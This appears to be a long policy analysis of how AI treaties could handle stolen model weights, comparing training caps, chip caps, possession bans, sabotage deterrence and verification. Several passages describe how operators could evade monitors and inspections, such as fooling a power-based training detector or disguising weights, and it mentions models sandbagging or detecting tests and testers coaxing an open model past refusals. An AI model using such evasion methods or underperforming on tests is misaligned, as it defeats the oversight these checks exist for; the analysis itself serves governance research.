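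The clause on force is poorly suited to theft because it requires credible evidence that a country is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim when someone develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation, so a thief who gave the model more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training would meet the test. A government that only used the model to hack foreign companies would not clearly meet it. Signatories would promise not to retaliate against one another for justified strikes, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise.

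Evidence would also be hard to get. A country outside the treaty has not agreed to inspections, and the draft encourages signatories to help detect dangerous projects in such countries but does not require them to. Signatories would depend on their intelligence agencies, and the published satellite methods become unreliable below about 10,000 chips.

A country could also sign, steal a rival's model and then withdraw. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must cooperate in showing that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous systems. The specific steps all concern hardware, requiring the country to hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It could still keep the stolen model and buy a few smuggled chips later.

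### Lessons from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the best evidence that a treaty can work even if some countries don't join. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. MIRI thinks an AI agreement should aim for at least as much adherence.

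Part of the explanation is that a country that steals the designs for a bomb still needs materials that are scarce and hard to make. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied plans for uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch company and took them home to Pakistan. Pakistan then had to build and run thousands of centrifuges, and needed most of a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya never got an enrichment plant working and gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

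Someone who steals a training method still needs a large number of AI chips to train a model, just as someone who steals centrifuge plans still needs a large plant to enrich uranium. Stealing a model's weights is like stealing the enriched uranium. AI chips are scarce because very few factories can make them, and this limits how much the thief can do with the model, but it no longer determines whether the thief has one.

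Unlike uranium, model weights also don't run out as a country uses them or gives them away. The IAEA plans its inspections on the assumption that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so a country that supplied an ally would have less for itself. A government with a stolen model could give copies to ten allies and lose only its exclusive hold on the model. Four nuclear-armed countries are outside the NPT, and most other countries still have no nuclear weapons. But a single country outside an AI treaty could publish a model and make it available to every country with enough chips to run it.

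Political pressure also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and much of it would work for AI. South Korea dropped a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and many American allies had less need for their own bombs because the United States protected them. Governments that rely on Washington or Beijing for trade or defence would have similar reasons not to steal American or Chinese models.

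However, pressure has worked mainly on countries that had not yet built a nuclear weapon. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not stop its programme. A nuclear programme usually takes years, which gives other governments time to find out and intervene, whereas a thief could have a finished AI model before anyone knew it was trying to steal one.

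### Open-weight models

Outsiders don't need to steal a model whose weights its developer has released, so the value of a theft depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Releasing weights also spreads a model more widely than most thefts would, and nobody can reverse it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete.

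The gap in hacking ability may be slightly longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index and identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

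If these gaps persist, theft would save an outsider only about half a year, after which it could download a model roughly as capable as the one it might steal today. It would also have little trouble with the downloaded model's safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers usually needed only a few more attempts to get it to cooperate.

However, models can improve a lot in a few months. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A thief who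 took an unreleased model could therefore gain a longer lead than the public comparisons suggest.

A treaty that stopped large training runs would freeze the gap between the best private models and the best public ones. If that gap were three months of progress, the signatories would already be living with public models nearly as capable as the stolen one. Theft would matter far more if the laboratories held much stronger private models when the treaty began. An outsider with many chips could also keep training and publishing new models, which would undermine the freeze for everyone.

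Neither China nor the United States has moved to stop open releases. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), President Xi encouraged openness in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these aims. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese open models are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

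Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Khawam begins with an American order of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which it could do because it controlled access to them. No developer can switch off a published or stolen copy, so chips are the most obvious place left to apply controls. Those controls would restrain large users much more than small ones, for the same reasons that an embargo on a thief would.

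### Deterrence by sabotage

States can threaten a rival with sabotage whether or not it has signed a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the great powers. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals face disaster whether that state succeeds or loses control of its system. They would therefore try to disable the project first, and every government knows this. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

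They describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the training data or hacking the chips so that they fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They doubt that any state could protect a leading project, because burying its data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They have little faith in voluntary pauses, since armed forces want the abilities that a pause would forbid, and they expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force.

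This reasoning is strongest against an outsider with many chips that keeps training after others have stopped, because its data centres would be hard to hide and defend. The reasoning is much weaker against a thief. A government that stole a model could put 16 H100s in an ordinary basement and would not need to bury a giant data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat theft as a way of enforcing the balance. Their ladder lists stealing model weights alongside secretly degrading a rival's training runs. A government that had stolen a model could claim to be preventing a monopoly. Between two great powers the claim might be partly true, since the leader would no longer be the only one with its best model. But Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, and they want states to track chips and secure weights to keep them from terrorists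 and small pariah states. An outsider that passed a stolen model to such groups would defeat that part of the strategy.

Critics doubt that the threat is as clear as the nuclear one. Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments see rival AI projects much less clearly than missile launches, have no agreed line that should trigger an attack, and cannot be sure that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold warned that a government watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals reduce such errors by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and inspecting one another's projects. An outsider that had refused a treaty's inspectors might refuse these inspections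 too.

Both objections are stronger after a theft, because there may be no training run to detect. Sabotage could also miss a hidden copy of the model. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, the IAEA spent months unable to verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A stolen model would be easier to hide, since it would fit on a drive the size of a wallet. A government that expected a strike might even deter it by threatening to publish the weights, at almost no loss to itself. The signatories would then have to decide whether disabling one cluster was worth the risk of the model becoming available to everyone.

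## Do limits on chips hold up better than limits on training runs?

After a model leaks, a limit on chips remains more effective than a limit on training runs. A party that steals a model can skip the training that a training-run cap restricts. A cap on chip stocks limits a party's computing for any purpose, so it still restricts how many copies of the stolen model the party can run and how quickly it can improve them. The cap stops mattering only when it is close to the number of chips needed to run one copy, which is 13 H100s for the reference model.

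Even so, a chip cap can't replace a training cap. Suppose a treaty relied on chip limits alone to make training another model like the reference model take at least ten years. One H100 would need about 3,200 years to do that training, so no country could keep more than about 320 of them. No government with an AI industry would accept so few, and a thief with 320 H100s could still run between 320 and 11,000 copies of a stolen model. At any limit that governments might accept, inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing.

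### What each limit covers after a theft

A training-run cap still has some use after a theft. It stops the thief, like everyone else, from openly building a better model, and inspectors are getting better at enforcing it on chips they can reach. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, training or running models. Kimpson fitted a detector to only the idle and inference recordings, without examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training periods, including those disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

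An operator could defeat this detector by secretly training a model while inspectors made the reference recording, because the detector would then treat training as normal. Like the current probe described earlier, it cannot reliably detect a stolen model, because it treats inference as permitted work and Kimpson tested it only on hidden training.

Training FLOP also accounts for less of a model's capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with a newsletter run by Google DeepMind staff, says that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on post-training and distillation.

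A thief could exploit the MIRI draft's definition of a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters. On a plain reading, that leaves out the computation a stolen model uses to write training material for a smaller one. A cap on chip stocks limits both writing the material and training the smaller model, because they use the same chips.

### The thresholds in recent proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. The other four concentrate on verification methods and leave the numbers open. The four with limits are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Two of these four also limit computing speed, in FLOP per second. The chip numbers in the table assume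 that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its full 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training run needs approval or a licence above | Training run banned above | Computing speed needs monitoring or a licence above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100s | No figure |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
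| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The speed limits seem to apply to a single cluster or AI system, not to a country's total stock of chips. They still restrict training, because a slower cluster takes longer to reach a given total. At 10^19 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take a little over three years, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would probably stop most developers well before its limit on training did. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the same run would take about four months.

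The reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train. For each proposal, the next table shows whether a laboratory could lawfully train a similar model, and how much a thief could do with a copy before any rule about computing speed applied.

| Proposal | Training the reference model again | Chips the thief can use without a licence or declaration | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Banned, 100 times over the limit | 16 H100s | 5 to 40 |
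| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Banned, 10 times over the limit | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | Allowed with a licence | About 100 H100s | 100 to 3,500 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Allowed with a licence | About 1,000 H100s | 1,000 to 35,000 |

The height of the training cap makes no difference to a thief, but the speed limit does. *Keep the Future Human* would let a thief have about 60 times as many unlicensed chips as the MIRI draft would, without having to hide them. A thief that obtained a licence on false pretences could run up to 350,000 copies on the largest cluster *A Narrow Path* allows, and ten times as many on the largest *Keep the Future Human* allows. But *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computation it takes, so a thief that improved the copy would break the rules sooner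 than under a numerical limit. None of these thresholds prohibits keeping a stolen copy.

Treaty parties could try to lower the allowance until the model no longer fits. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100-equivalents might be too many and mention 8 as a possible replacement. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which would still hold the reference model's weights if the thief rounded them to half a byte each, leaving room for 2 to 20 copies on long tasks. The allowance would have to fall to six H100s to shut the model out entirely, and the rule would then cover many more small businesses and university laboratories.

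Even limits on AI chips would not stop a patient thief from running a stolen model. Hobbyists have run DeepSeek's large models at a few tokens a second on servers with plenty of ordinary memory and no AI chips. That is too slow for a business, but one such server could write tens of thousands of words a day, and it would go undetected under a treaty that counts only AI chips.

### Why inspectors can count chips

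Chips are easier to count than FLOP or files because few companies can make them. Most AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines and come from versions of one TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory to processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no alternative comes close in scale or in the share of chips that work.

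The MIRI draft requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory. They could tell AI chips from the phone chips made on some of the same production lines, because AI chips carry far more high-bandwidth memory and have special circuits for the multiplications used in AI models. There is a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which for thirteen years let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh large vehicles as they left and, in some cases, x-ray them.

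China's own chip industry makes limits on chips harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips, and they cite Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster that inspectors would have to monitor. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made fairly advanced processors with older lithography machines, so control over ASML's newest machines does not stop it. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as Taiwanese ones. The Chinese government would have the best opportunity to divert chips from the Chinese plants, and it is one of the two governments that the treaty most needs to check. As China's output grows, a count based on a few foreign suppliers will miss more of the world's chips.

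Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the supply of new chips with today's technology, partly because plants for leading AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret. Secret plants would become more practical if small numbers of weaker chips were enough to break an agreement. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that hidden clusters would by then be the bigger problem, since a chip plant is easier to find than the clusters it supplies.

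The best argument for limits on chips is that chips wear out and have to be replaced, while a thief can copy stolen weights as often as it likes. If the controls on new chips worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began, because the hidden stock could only shrink after that.

Chip controls are least reliable when the number of chips is very small. Koopmanschap and Barten note that stealing chips, for example in transit, gets easier as a violator needs fewer of them, and a thief with stolen weights could need only two servers of eight H100s each.

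### A cap on yearly production

A proposal can count chips without capping them. Of the eight proposals, only the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of measures includes no cap on the total number of chips a country may hold.

The MIRI draft includes an optional cap on chip production to prevent stockpiling. If the Executive Council imposed the cap, it should leave enough chips to replace ageing ones and modestly expand approved uses. Scher and colleagues restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory keeps producing more. Selling equipment, even to another party to the agreement, would need the consent of the whole council.

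By a rough calculation, capping chip production at replacement level would allow about a ninth of the chips needed to sustain recent growth for another year. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. If a fifth of them wore out each year, the cap would allow about 4 million new ones a year. Epoch AI also found that the world's total AI computing speed recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Another year at that rate would take about 36 million new H100-equivalents, including replacements. After three years at that rate, an uncapped world would have nearly 18 times as much computing as a capped one.

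Limiting chips would mean much less AI for medicine, software and customers of every kind, including for uses that pose no danger. A cap on training runs would sacrifice much less, because companies could keep adding chips to serve existing models. But that growth would make model theft a bigger problem, since each year's production would give a cheating government more chips to divert and more legitimate data centres in which to hide a stolen model.

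### Who gets how many chips

A cap on chip stocks would also require governments to agree on how many chips each country should have. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China. Freezing stocks at today's levels would lock in that ratio, and China would have little reason to agree. An equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up about eight-ninths of its AI computing.

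Naval arms control ran into the same difficulty. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, not its lead of a few months in research, because more chips mean more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers across the economy and the armed forces. If China stole the best American model, the research lead would disappear, but the United States could still run nine times as many copies. A training-run cap would preserve that advantage, so Washington may find it easier to accept than a chip cap that moved the two countries toward parity.

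In practice, the advantage could be smaller than nine to one. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million H100-equivalents to Chinese buyers, nearly as many as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. A Chinese project that used them all on a stolen model would have about as much computing power as one leading American laboratory.

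The parties would also have to agree on a starting count of chips. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they want compulsory searches because they don't trust voluntary declarations. They think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A production cap does nothing about chips that a government hid before signing. If the cap also required owners to scrap chips, governments would probably have to pay for them. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion.

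Better chips would erode an agreed limit unless the parties counted computing power instead of chips. Suppose a country replaced a fifth of its chips each year, one for one, with new ones 30 percent faster than the previous year's. After five years it would have the same number of chips and 2.35 times the computing speed. Measuring the stock in H100-equivalents would avoid this, although the parties would also have to count memory.

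A more efficient chip also uses less electricity for the same work, so a cluster with a given amount of computing power becomes easier to hide. For this reason, the MIRI draft's research ban covers better AI chips and better ways of making them. It also covers better training methods, which would weaken caps on both chips and training runs.

### Monitoring chips instead of destroying them

Some supporters of a halt would go further and remove the chips altogether. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them.

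Their main reason is that people could keep using today's AI. They also want countries to gain something by joining, and the right to own and run AI chips under supervision is the most obvious reward. Another major reason is their belief that inspectors can track chips and verify how they are used, so the extra breakout time doesn't clearly justify switching everything off. They describe the choice as an attempt to balance political viability against effectiveness and admit that they may not have struck the best balance.

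Their reasoning depends on inference being mostly harmless and training being what needs to be prevented. A theft weakens it, because a government could run the stolen model on declared chips and present this as ordinary inference. Destroying chips would work much better against secret training, or a stolen model running at large scale, than against a small operation that uses a stolen model for hacking. If governments destroyed 99.99 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 2,000 would remain, enough for more than 150 clusters that could each hold the reference model.

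### Limits on the share of chips used for research

A newer proposal would restrict how companies divide their computing, rather than their chip stocks or individual training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies spend a smaller share of their computing on making models more capable and a larger share on customers and safety work. In the paper's example, a company would cut capabilities research from about two thirds of its computing to 20 percent and raise the share that serves customers from about a fifth to about half. No company would have to switch off chips, so this design avoids much of the cost of a production cap.

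A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who or what agent started it, the type of chip and the time it took. It would also record the model used for each inference job and link to the code and data for each research job. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on training methods, the production of training data, and any internal use of models that supports either. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 other projects chosen at random, weighted by how much computing they used. An outside auditor would check the totals and descriptions.

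Dean and Larsen say the basic version of this scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With extra auditing, they argue, the error could stay at around 6 percent even under that pressure. They worry most that a company could use computing outside its own audited systems or label capabilities research as something else, and they note that either could happen without anyone deliberately lying. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

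In the version of the proposal on their blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They expect the delay to be too little on its own and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise recommends turning any American slowdown into an international one as early as possible.

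One advantage of capping research rather than training is that it leaves fewer new methods to steal. If laboratories only delay their large training runs while research continues, they accumulate better methods that nobody has used yet. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that China could steal these methods or that they could spread in other ways.

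But the cap would also narrow the lead of the laboratories that obey it. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development in 2025. If capabilities research had been capped at 15 percent of its whole fleet, it could have used about 260,000 for that work. A thief improving a stolen model with 10,000 hidden chips would then have about 4 percent as much research computing as OpenAI, instead of about 1 percent. OpenAI would pull ahead more slowly, even though the thief would advance no faster than before.

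Whether auditors could detect a stolen model depends on where it runs. The most likely thief is a government, which company auditors would not inspect, and a covert cluster would not appear in any logs they check. Lifland argues more generally that audits must establish both how many chips a company has and what it does with them.

If the thief were an audited company, the logs might help. An auditor could check them for a stolen model in much the same way as for a model the company had promised to hold back. But the company writes the logs, so it could list the stolen model under the name of one of its own, or run it inside a research job, for which the logs record no model name. To catch this, an auditor would need a way to recognise the model from its answers or its weights.

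The claimed error is also far too large for this purpose. If it means 6 percent of all a company's computing, a company the size of OpenAI in 2025 could misreport about 104,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times the 16 that a stolen model needs. The random sample of 30 projects could do better if the auditor understood each description. If the company hid the stolen model among its other research projects, which take 11 percent of its computing in Dean and Larsen's example, a project on 1,000 chips would have about a 98 percent chance of appearing in at least one report over a year, but a project on 16 chips would have about a 6 percent chance.

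Other ways of deciding where to look have the same bias toward large jobs. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether they are capabilities research. That is a sensible way to slow AI research, but it would put a stolen model helping a few hackers near the bottom of the list. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls instead for evidence about each job, in a form that the operator can't later pass off as evidence of a different one. Such records could show which model ran on every chip that inspectors know about, but they would not cover chips that a thief had kept off the register.

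## Could a treaty ban having a model, and not only training one?

A government that runs a stolen model on 16 H100s breaks no rule about chips, and it breaks no rule about training unless it trains the model further. A possession limit would close this gap on paper by forbidding parties to hold the weights of certain models, whoever trained them. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such rule. Its first article bans only developing or deploying superintelligence, so a party could keep a stolen copy of any lesser model indefinitely. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, members without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture "or otherwise acquire" them, so stealing a finished bomb would itself be a breach.

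A limit on possessing a model could exempt its developer or apply to everyone. If it exempted the developer, the leading country would give up nothing, so its rivals might refuse to sign. If it applied to everyone, a copy found anywhere would be evidence of a breach, but the developer would have to give up a product that might have cost billions.

### What the ban would add

No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime. A country that loses a model to foreign spies can prosecute any it catches, but it can't claim that a treaty was broken. Under a possession limit, the country that stole the model would be in breach for as long as it kept the copy. The Vienna Convention lets a state that is specially affected by a serious breach suspend a treaty in its dealings with the violator, so the victim would have legal grounds to resume training or turn away the violator's inspectors.

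The victim could also use the treaty's own procedures. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the party hand over AI hardware, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend sabotage or force.

A state that stole a model would also have to give it up, although proving that it had done so is a separate problem. The duty would also bind a later government that inherited the stolen model, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bound Albania. Albania joined the convention in 1994, found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a Communist-era bunker eight years later, and declared and destroyed the stock.

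A possession limit might also encourage insiders to report stolen models. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An engineer who reports that a spy agency is running a stolen model on 16 chips may not be protected under those terms, but clearly would be if the treaty banned possession.

National laws against possession would probably deter companies more than governments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. A cloud company might likewise refuse to host a model if its managers could go to prison for it, but a spy agency acting on orders has little to fear from its own country's courts.

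### What it would not add

Banning possession would give inspectors no new way to detect a stolen copy of a model. Nuclear inspectors can often find traces of material after it has gone. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Model weights leave no such residue, and if the thief keeps them encrypted, erasing a 32-byte key makes a terabyte of weights unreadable.

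The draft's challenge inspections would give a thief plenty of time to do this. A government would have 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council requested it, though inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The request would also need the agreement of every council member, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes against it within 12 hours.

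A government that did not have a banned model would also struggle to prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the burden of proving a negative among the difficulties of checking AI agreements. Under a possession limit, accusations would be easy to make and almost impossible to refute, which could damage a treaty between governments that already distrust each other.

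Compliance would therefore depend largely on each government not wanting the model. One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* imagines that Washington and Beijing both have a method for building superintelligence that either could use undetected. Each would have to refuse to use it while knowing that the other might not, which the commenter thinks requires much more fear of the technology than signing a deal does. The same is true of a stolen model, although governments would fear an ordinary model less.

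### When is a copy still the same model?

A ban on having a model has to define what it covers, and a thief will rarely keep the stolen file unchanged. The thief in the reference case has to round every weight to one byte to fit the model on 13 chips. Further training changes the weights, and distillation produces a separate model with none of the original weights.

The treaty could define a banned model by its file, its training history or its abilities. The table shows what each definition would cover if inspectors had the model in front of them.

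| What the party holds | Defined by file | Defined by training history | Defined by abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A copy with rounded weights | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it keeps the ability |
| A copy with further training | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it keeps the ability |
| A smaller model distilled from it | Not covered | Depends on how much of its training came from the original | Covered if it keeps the ability |
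| An equally able model trained independently | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The simplest way to check whether one model is a copy of another is to compare their files. Inspectors can compute a short code, called a hash, from each file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But changing one weight in a trillion produces a different hash. Inspectors could instead measure how similar two sets of weights are, because light further training changes most weights only slightly, while separate training runs produce unrelated weights. A thief could respond by shuffling the units within each layer and adjusting the next layer to match, without changing any of the model's answers. Inspectors could often undo the shuffle, but they would need the original weights, which the owner would be reluctant to hand over.

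A definition based on training history would cover rounded and retrained copies, but for distillation, negotiators would have to choose how much of a model's training data must come from another model for it to count as a descendant. Text written by AI models is now common on the internet, so almost every new model learns something from older ones. At a thousand words each, the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported would total about 21 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would make up about 0.14 percent of a training set that size. With a threshold of 1 percent, a model trained on that set would not count as a descendant.

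The draft by Scher and colleagues already depends on a distinction of this kind, because its limit on further training of older models is ten times lower than its limit on training new ones. A thief who distilled a stolen model into one with new weights would apparently be training a new model, subject to the higher limit.

A treaty could make the history test easier to apply by banning any model above a certain size unless its holder could produce a record of its training. Honest developers would have such a record, and forging one would be difficult. Someone who falsely claimed to have trained the reference model under the treaty would have to invent 117 days of work by 10,000 chips that inspectors had been counting. The rule would be weakest for models trained before the treaty, because a government could register an already stolen model as its own.

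### Capability caps

A definition based on abilities would avoid the question of whether one model was derived from another. It would cover any model that could, for example, break into well-defended networks without help, and exclude derived models too weak to matter. It would in effect cap the capabilities of models that people hold as well as those they build, and inspectors would have to enforce the cap by testing models.

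*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how this could work for declared models. A rule could, for example, require developers to measure how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Inspectors would first confirm that the operator's models and their outputs came from the computation it declared, and then confirm the test results.

The evidence would come from six largely independent sources, which the paper calls layers. Three are the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies described earlier. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure power use. For a capability cap, the technical layers would mainly help show that the model in use was the one tested, since an operator could otherwise submit a weak model and run a strong one. According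 to the paper, operators could probably get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Owners would also want to keep their models secret during the tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival governments could jointly build and check a data centre that ran computations on one side's secrets without revealing them to the other. They think governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

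Even a perfectly run test shows only what a model did on that occasion. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model may also deliberately do badly, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open problems in testing, along with groups of models that work together. Better prompting could also push a model over the cap years after it passed the test, with no change to its weights. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability tests are not on track to fill the role people expect of them.

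These problems matter less for a stolen model, because it would never be tested. Scher makes this point about secret development, and it applies equally to a secret copy. The six layers would not help much either, because they are designed for much larger projects.

For declared chips, Scher suggests approving particular models instead of trying to measure every model's abilities. This would also make the file test useful, because changing one weight can get a stolen model off a list of banned files but can't get it onto a list of approved ones. But companies would need approval for every customised version of a model, and inspectors would need the chips to report accurately what they were running. Scher points out that the closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record. An approved list also wouldn't cover unmonitored chips.

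A treaty could also limit what future models learn, so that stealing one would be less useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries agree on which knowledge is especially dangerous and remove it from training data. They consider this moderately easy to do but harder to verify. Scher gives the example of capping computer code at 5 percent of training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. A thief could try to add the missing knowledge with further training, but would need the data and computing power.

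### The cap in *AI 2040*

The capability cap in *AI 2040* would rise until the mid-2030s, then stop at what Rodriguez and Cox call "top-expert-dominating AI", which would match the best human experts while working faster and more cheaply. The plan therefore depends on testers being able to tell when a model has reached that level, though they have no proven way to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

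It also relies on keeping the models inside guarded data centres, which according to Astral Codex Ten is its main safeguard in case the models prove untrustworthy. This confinement matters more because the cap allows models that can do expert AI research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's advice against publishing the weights of leading models, because covert projects could use them to race to superintelligence. In the scenario, going from top-expert AI to superintelligence takes only two months without a deal, though a thief with few chips would take longer.

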